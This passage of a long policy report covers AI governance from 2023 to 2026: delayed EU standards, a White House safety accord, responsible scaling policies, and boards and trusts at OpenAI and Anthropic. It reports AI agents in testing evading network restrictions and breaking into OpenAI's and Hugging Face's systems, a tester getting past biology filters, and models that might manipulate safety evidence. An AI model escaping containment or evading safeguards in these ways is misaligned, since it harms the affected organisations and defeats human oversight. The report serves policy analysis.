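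This arrangement made the law depend on committees that had no power to pass it and faced no penalty for being late. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards to be ready by the end of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and the first of the main drafts did not go out for public comment until October 2025. The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems such as those that sort job applicants were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, arguing that companies could not reasonably comply without the standards. The European Parliament and member states agreed in May 2026 to delay these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. They delayed the duties for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

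Consensus on a new technology takes time, so the delay does not prove that anyone was stalling. But many of the experts who write the standards work for companies that will have to follow them, and those companies lost nothing when the work ran late. The delay did not affect the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted a code of practice to take the place of the missing standards.

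### The accord of September 2026

The American government returned to joint promises in 2026, after AI models broke into other organisations' computers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

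On 29 September President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Zuckerberg had suggested the idea and circulated the draft, according to reports by Semafor and Politico cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

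The text is less than 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four "layers":

- **Internal controls.** Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They also make sure that models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
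- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider assesses whether the controls are working.
- **An independent committee of the board.** Its directors receive reports from the company's teams and from the auditor, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law "over time".

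At first the accord had no deadlines either. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the government's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
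| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check that it is complying |

All six companies pass the ability test for these requests. Each can decide alone, is legally free to do so and can easily afford an auditor. Each can also make its own models somewhat safer even if its rivals do nothing. A company that misses the deadlines will therefore find it hard to argue that it was unable to meet them.

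The requests are easy to meet partly because they are modest. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised them before. All six had also signed the Seoul commitments, in which they promised not to build or release a model whose risks they could not control. None of the accord's four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop.

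The accord is, however, an advance in how companies are checked. Stelling and colleagues had found that seven of the 12 Seoul frameworks contained nothing on internal audit, while the accord calls for internal checks, an outside auditor and a board committee to hear from both. How much this achieves will depend on the auditors. Companies must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, but have set no deadline for the audits. Because the standards are internal, an auditor may end up checking only whether a company follows its own rules.

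Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and calls the lack of oversight a "giant loophole". Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may carry them out, but the concern is reasonable. American accountants largely policed themselves until the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts. In 2002 Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The AI companies choose and pay their auditors, and no equivalent board inspects those auditors.

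The government has some ways to pressure the companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told the companies in October to report incidents. Its leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely claimed to have kept its promises could face legal trouble, even though the accord is not binding.

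### Who did not sign

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the other leaders agreed on the accord, but their companies did not sign it. Both companies had signed the 2023 and 2024 commitments and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Two weeks before the lunch, Microsoft's AI division had published a draft code of conduct for its own models.

The accord also includes no developer from outside the United States. On the day of the signing, Trump said he had not wanted to do much with China on AI "because we're leading". Chinese companies have made separate promises. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes commitments by 17 Chinese developers to define acceptable levels of risk and manage risk throughout a model's life. The Seoul commitments came closest to covering both countries' companies, but none of the three Chinese signatories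 published a framework.

Signing the accord does not solve the problem of companies releasing their models' weights. Meta and Nvidia have both released weights and both signed the accord. They can test a model before publishing it, but once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot monitor, repair or withdraw every copy. Anyone with the necessary skill can also remove the model's safeguards. The accord's promise to monitor models in use therefore means much less for these models than for those that customers can reach only through the company's servers.

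These absences do less damage to the current accord than they would to an agreement to slow down, which would fail because the missing companies could overtake the signatories. An audit costs little compared with training a frontier model, so paying for one hardly sets a signatory back, and it may prevent an accident whatever happens in Beijing or at Microsoft. But the accord can't reduce the danger from non-signatories' models.

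### Early law or a shared excuse

Supporters of joint promises hope that they set norms that legislators later make compulsory. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Yoshua Bengio welcomes the promises but says that formal regulation would have to back them up. This has partly happened, as both the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, require large developers to have frameworks like those promised in Seoul. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

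A law of this kind can also encourage weak promises, because a company that can be fined only for breaking its own framework is safest writing a vague one. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one lab lowers its standards, competition gives the others a reason to do the same.

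Critics fear that joint promises give companies and governments an excuse not to act. A company can point to the group's pledge when asked what it has done, and a government can point to it when asked for a law. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" on the day of the accord and promised never to "stifle" the technology. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start".

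The accord had not quieted demands for legislation by December, if that was its aim. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals in Congress, all of which would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. No group of companies had offered anything like that. The record since 2023 supports the hopeful view for promises that outsiders can easily check, such as publishing a framework, which legislators took up. It gives much less reason to expect companies to turn a promise to stop into a firm rule on their own.

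The industry could still get a decision procedure of its own. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may allow the leading companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. Expulsion is serious because federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong. An AI company could leave a voluntary body and carry on as before, so the industry would still need a legislature to make membership compulsory if it wanted to govern itself.

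## Safety thresholds that one company sets for itself, 2023 to 2026

A company can write safety rules for itself without waiting for its rivals or a legislature. In a *responsible scaling policy*, a developer decides in advance what level of model capability will require stronger safeguards, and promises to stop if it can't provide them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. In February 2026 it withdrew its promise to stop unilaterally, arguing that one company's restraint could make the world less safe if its rivals carried on.

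### METR's design

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy in 2023 with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) divides such a policy into five parts. The developer sets limits, meaning dangerous abilities it could not handle safely with its current protections. It describes those protections, tests its models often enough to notice a limit approaching, and plans its response if a model passes one. It also makes itself accountable, for instance by letting outsiders check its work. Later policies call the limit a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards.

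Suppose the threshold is the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. The company tests each new model for this ability. If the model falls well short, work continues as before. If it reaches the threshold, the company needs filters that block dangerous requests and enough security to stop criminals from stealing the model's weights. If either is missing, the company holds the model back and trains nothing more capable until it has both.

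The ability of the company's own model triggers the promise, so the promise appears to hold whatever rivals do, but METR suggested an exception. In some cases, a developer could keep scaling if it believed that other companies' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted every other way of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would meanwhile work with governments to restrain everyone, itself included. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

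Supporters had different hopes for the promise to stop. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger (2023), then a researcher at Anthropic, imagined labs committing to stop at set levels of capability and resuming only once they had met safety targets. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, thought voluntary action by companies would not be enough, and valued the policies mainly because they could help bring about effective regulation.

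Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite of its policy, and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) lists three original goals: to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He puts a substantial voluntary pause under the heading "Not a core goal". He thought such policies might lead a few developers far ahead of the rest to slow down somewhat, but this was never a major part of his hopes.

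### Anthropic's promise, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic modelled its first policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, set stricter safeguards for more capable models. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them as it learned more. Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophes as large-scale devastation directly caused by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

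The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But it also widened the exception for rivals. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, in 2023 Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From 2024 it could do so if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, provided Anthropic pressed the US government to regulate.

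Anthropic also changed requirements that it had struggled to meet. In its log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) reports that under the first version it completed one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The second version lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, and that month it switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

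| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Introduces the safety levels and the promise to stop |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and widens the exception for rivals |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two and adds one for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
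| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Separates the company's own plans from advice to the industry and drops the promise to stop |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold and states that the company remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
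| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefines the research threshold again and limits who must see unredacted risk reports |

A model would cross the lower research threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to show how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that it was becoming harder to be sure. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold two weeks later.

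### What version 3.0 separates

For each capability threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists two sets of safeguards. The first is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and the second is what it thinks every frontier developer should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic promises to argue for the safeguards in the second set but says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

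Anthropic says it withdrew the promise because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was acting on a prediction.

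Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point for Anthropic's future safeguards. The company previously began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards and must strengthen them only if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. Its existing ASL-3 protections stay in place either way.

Two publications partly replace the promise to stop. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets, not "hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, gives the company's view of how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high but proceeds partly because its own models add little to it, the report must also describe rivals' safeguards and Anthropic's efforts to bring about regulation.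 This preserves some of the openness in METR's exception, but Anthropic only has to report what it has tried, while METR wanted a developer to exhaust its other options first.

### The row on automated research

The automated research row matters most, because AI that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the current version in November, counts the threshold as reached if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

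The second route requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at double the normal rate, which it defines as two years' worth of normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Yearly gains multiply, so the doubled rate would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

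The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose human researchers were running out of ideas and would now manage only a threefold gain in a year, but AI kept the gain at ninefold, equal to the fastest past rate. That is double the expected rate, since two years of threefold gains make a ninefold gain, but it is not double the fastest past rate. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because AI would only be offsetting a slowdown. This rule is reasonable if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI could be doing most of the research before the threshold was met.

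| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves or users backed by powerful states | Run ambitious security research projects, and become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them | Make a strong argument that neither theft nor use of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
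| Malicious staff | Log all critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour | Make a strong argument that even the chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe |
| Models with harmful goals | Examine its models' behaviour systematically and test its methods for doing so | Make a strong argument that the models are unlikely to cause catastrophe on their own, allowing for evidence they may have manipulated |
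| Errors in the company's own judgment | Publish its findings and have at least one independent expert review them | Ideally, let outside bodies decide whether each developer's argument is good enough |

Almost all of the company column is work to do, while most of the industry column is results to demonstrate, so Anthropic could finish everything in its own column and still be unable to show that its models were safe. By April 2026 it had met one Roadmap goal by launching the security research projects, but the launch did not in itself make any model harder to steal. The red-teaming goal required a more definite result. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters.

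### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of the policy sets out three scenarios in which Anthropic's duties depend on its rivals. In these scenarios, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the automated research threshold. The last two rows of the table below are cases that the scenarios leave open.

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Yes, until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer has a significant lead |
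| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Yes, until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Not necessarily, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
| The race is close, and at least one rival cannot show that it has contained the risk | No |
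| Anthropic cannot tell how capable or careful its rivals are | No fixed rule; it will use its best judgment |

Anthropic adds that it may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. But it makes no promise for the fourth case, a close race with a careless competitor, which is the situation it cited as its reason for rewriting the policy. One careless competitor is also enough to release Anthropic from its commitment in the second scenario, even if all the others are careful.

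The second scenario also can't start joint restraint. Suppose there are only two frontier developers, both with this clause, and neither can yet show that its models are safe. Neither has to delay, because neither has evidence that the other is safe. If both were already safe, the clause would discourage either from becoming less safe. It could therefore help preserve existing caution, but the first company to become careful would have to act without it. Karnofsky sees these clauses as signals of Anthropic's intentions rather than a solution to the coordination problem. He points out that it is very hard to know how good a competitor's safeguards are, or how capable its unreleased models may be.

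### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main competitors also allowed for rivals' behaviour in their safety frameworks. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies revised their frameworks in 2025.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own safety requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

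The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework is looser. It recommends some safeguards for the industry as a whole, because they do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. Google's own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google separated what it would do from what everyone should do a year before Anthropic did. It attracted much less criticism, perhaps because it had never made as strong a promise as Anthropic had.

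| Policy | What rivals must do | What the company may then do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's design, 2023 | Create an unacceptable risk by scaling | Continue scaling | Try everything else first, and admit that its own scaling is unsafe |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards | Press the US government to regulate |
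| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Stay close in the race while at least one cannot show that it is safe | Proceed without meeting its own advice to the industry | Report the risk, and get board and trust approval if comparison with rivals is a major reason |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Build or release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, and stay safer than the rival |
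| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | Decline to follow its own | None in the clause |

OpenAI's clause protects best against companies weakening their safeguards in response to one another. If two companies both followed it, neither could justify dropping to the other's level, because each would have to remain the safer of the two. A third company without such a rule could still lead both to weaken their safeguards, though not quite to its own level. The clause depends on OpenAI judging its rival's safeguards correctly, and Karnofsky thinks companies lack that kind of knowledge.

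### Could Anthropic have kept its promise?

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it reported from its own experience that one company could put ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. Anthropic built classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and has improved them since May 2025. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved the same resistance to misuse without the policy, because the work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities. The safeguards can still fail. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, an outside tester reported getting past the biology filters after roughly 40 hours of work, a flaw since patched.

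The evidence on biological weapons was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more, and the results were still unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence that worried Anthropic was too weak to alarm anyone else.

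Anthropic's evidence that some safeguards were impossible came from RAND, an American research institute that has defined five security levels for model weights. The highest, SL5, should stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND considers it "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will probably require help from the national security community. This shows that no company could reach SL5 alone, but Anthropic asks for roughly SL4 in its industry column, even for automated research, and RAND's statement does not show that SL4 is impossible.

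Karnofsky argues more broadly that Anthropic could not have protected its weights from state-backed thieves within about two years unless it paused development, perhaps for years, or prioritized security so heavily that the effect was similar. He may well be right. But the old policy was a promise to stop if the safeguards were missing, and a company can keep that promise by stopping, even when the safeguards are impossible to build.

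Anthropic could decide to pause on its own, because its board approves the policy and its leaders control its training runs. Antitrust law can be an obstacle to a joint pause, but it was not one here because no rival had to agree. Anthropic could have withstood a short delay, but a pause of several years might have driven away its customers and investors, which would have been more than it could bear. Nobody knows how long a pause would have lasted, because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it had to act on it.

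Karnofsky mainly objects that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve too little. He expected some companies close behind to treat it as an opportunity, and politicians to see Anthropic as "deluded and over-alarmist". He also thought a company in the lead would have more credibility calling for everyone to stop than one that had dropped out. He goes further than Anthropic's official explanation in that he does not "think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem", because he doubts that every rival wants restraint. If so, assurances between companies will not help, and somebody has to compel the unwilling ones.

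Karnofsky also argues that the promise did harm before Anthropic had to keep it. Staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had could have forced the company to pause. Karnofsky felt this pressure himself, though he does not think staff made unreasonable decisions. He expects them to find it easier to report risks honestly now that doing so would not force a pause. He compares the new goals to a runner's goal of beating a personal best instead of the world record.

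This is a good argument against a badly designed promise, but it does not show that Anthropic was unable to keep it. The company could not have built the strongest safeguards alone, and it might not have survived a very long pause. But it could have begun one, and it chose not to commit to that in advance because it thought a pause would set it back while adding little safety. Karnofsky comes close to conceding this when he writes that he does not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's pauses later in 2026 would test that prediction.

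Williams and Freund were dismayed at first but became more favourable. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think admitting its constraints was better than keeping a promise it would not honour. They still see a loss, because breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny, and a pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved others to act. They think a Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable while justifying a release will not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

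They also point out that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. They argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It has since taken a step in that direction. Its October roadmap included plans for a policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

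The angriest objections were about honesty. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment on Karnofsky's essay that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He said they had also dismissed his warning that no company could protect its weights from state-backed hackers without drastic measures. If his account is right, Anthropic cannot claim that it learned of this difficulty only by trying. Habryka compared the company to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

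Hubinger, whose earlier comments Habryka had quoted, replied that he had only been explaining the policy's conditions for pausing at the time, not promising that the policy would never change. The written policy partly supports him, since Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it. But a commitment that the company can withdraw whenever it becomes burdensome gives outsiders little to rely on. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. When other readers said people had chosen jobs partly because of that impression, he answered that he had seen few specific examples.

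Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was willing in 2023 to call such policies "conditional pause commitments". In 2026 he welcomed Anthropic's decision to announce the change before it had to, but he considered the change a broken promise that would make future agreements harder to trust. Any other lab that now offers to pause if its rivals do will have to explain why its offer is more reliable than Anthropic's was.

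### The threshold met in November 2026

Anthropic judged that it had reached the automated research threshold less than nine months after rewriting the policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company reported this. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. On 2 November, in documents for its planned initial public offering, it warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, though it was unsure.

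METR examined the August findings with access to unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

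A wider study came out the same day. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its central estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz feared that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI, might be less than a year away, but he did not consider it inevitable, writing that "the labs could choose to stop."

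Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, the evidence could help other developers move faster. Competition therefore limits what Anthropic will disclose as well as what it will promise. The forecasts behind the November decision also remain largely private.

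Under the old policy, reaching a threshold of this kind would have required much stronger safeguards or a pause, unless Anthropic used its exception relating to rivals. Under version 3.4, reaching it triggers the work in the company column, and a delay only if one of the first two scenarios in Appendix A applies. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". It had not said which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders could not tell whether its lead over rivals was large enough to require a delay.

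## Boards, employees and whistleblowers inside AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's chief executive or board could order a model delayed, but the staff would have to carry out the order, and investors and customers could make the delay costly. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes the missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all promise to benefit humanity. The public has no vote in these companies, so whether they keep that promise depends largely on who inside them can overrule whom. OpenAI's directors tested their authority in November 2023 when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

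### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board looked unusually free to put safety before profit. It ran a non-profit that controlled the commercial company, whose investors had accepted terms advising them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Their only public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

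Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, as The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* recounts.

Several of those involved testified in 2026 in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had set out the case against Altman in a 52-page document. Robertson and Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, report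 that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" rather than a single offence, and that she had learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter.

Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had signed the staff letter. But she testified that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and criticised how the board had removed him. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him.

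The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, and no law prevented it. They may even have thought the non-profit could accept the damage to the company, since the staff letter accused them of saying that the company's destruction could be "consistent with the mission". But they failed the ability test on changing the outcome, because if they had kept to their decision, many of the same people would probably have built the same systems at Microsoft, with no non-profit overseeing them.

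OpenAI's employees had more power than the few who resigned from Google over Project Maven, because Google could have replaced a few people but OpenAI could not have replaced over 90% of its staff at once. They did not use this power to make OpenAI safer. Many had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares valued the company at $86 billion. The directors had also given them little reason to accept Altman's dismissal, because they offered no example of what he had done.

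### What OpenAI's non-profit can do now

OpenAI announced a plan in December 2024 that would have ended the non-profit's control, then dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On 28 October 2025 it completed a different restructuring. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated mission as well as shareholders' returns. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the Foundation's stake as 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. The Foundation keeps control through special voting rights, which let it appoint all the company's directors.

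California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety. Delaware's more specific terms bar the company's directors from considering stockholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

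The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, welcomes this but notes that OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee made the requests. The coalition found no public sign that the committee, made up of part-time directors, had its own staff.

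It also asks what the committee knew before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". By September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone had told the committee about the company's earlier failures to contain its models. The power to halt releases does little to prevent harm from a model still in testing unless the people who hold that power learn of the danger in time.

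The Foundation and the company also have mostly the same directors. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed to its board Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had argued in 2023 that voluntary action by companies would not be enough. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, he and Kolter are the only ones of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board, so the other nine are supposed to oversee decisions they helped to make.

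No court has decided whether the restructuring betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. Musk's lawsuit raised the question, but the jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). The new structure does not stop employees from leaving together, which they threatened to do when they defeated the board in 2023.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gave some control to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust's main power is to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, reports that one of those four seats was empty in October 2026. Shareholders had elected the other three directors, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela. If the Trust's three directors and the shareholders'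 three voted against each other, Dario Amodei would break the tie, so the Trust's directors could not outvote the others until the Trust filled the vacancy.

The Trust cannot order Anthropic to stop training or withhold a model. Under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve each Risk Report and decide what to do about it. They then send it to the board and the Trust. Changes in April 2026 required Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly, and let the Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. The board must consult the Trust before changing the policy but does not need its consent.

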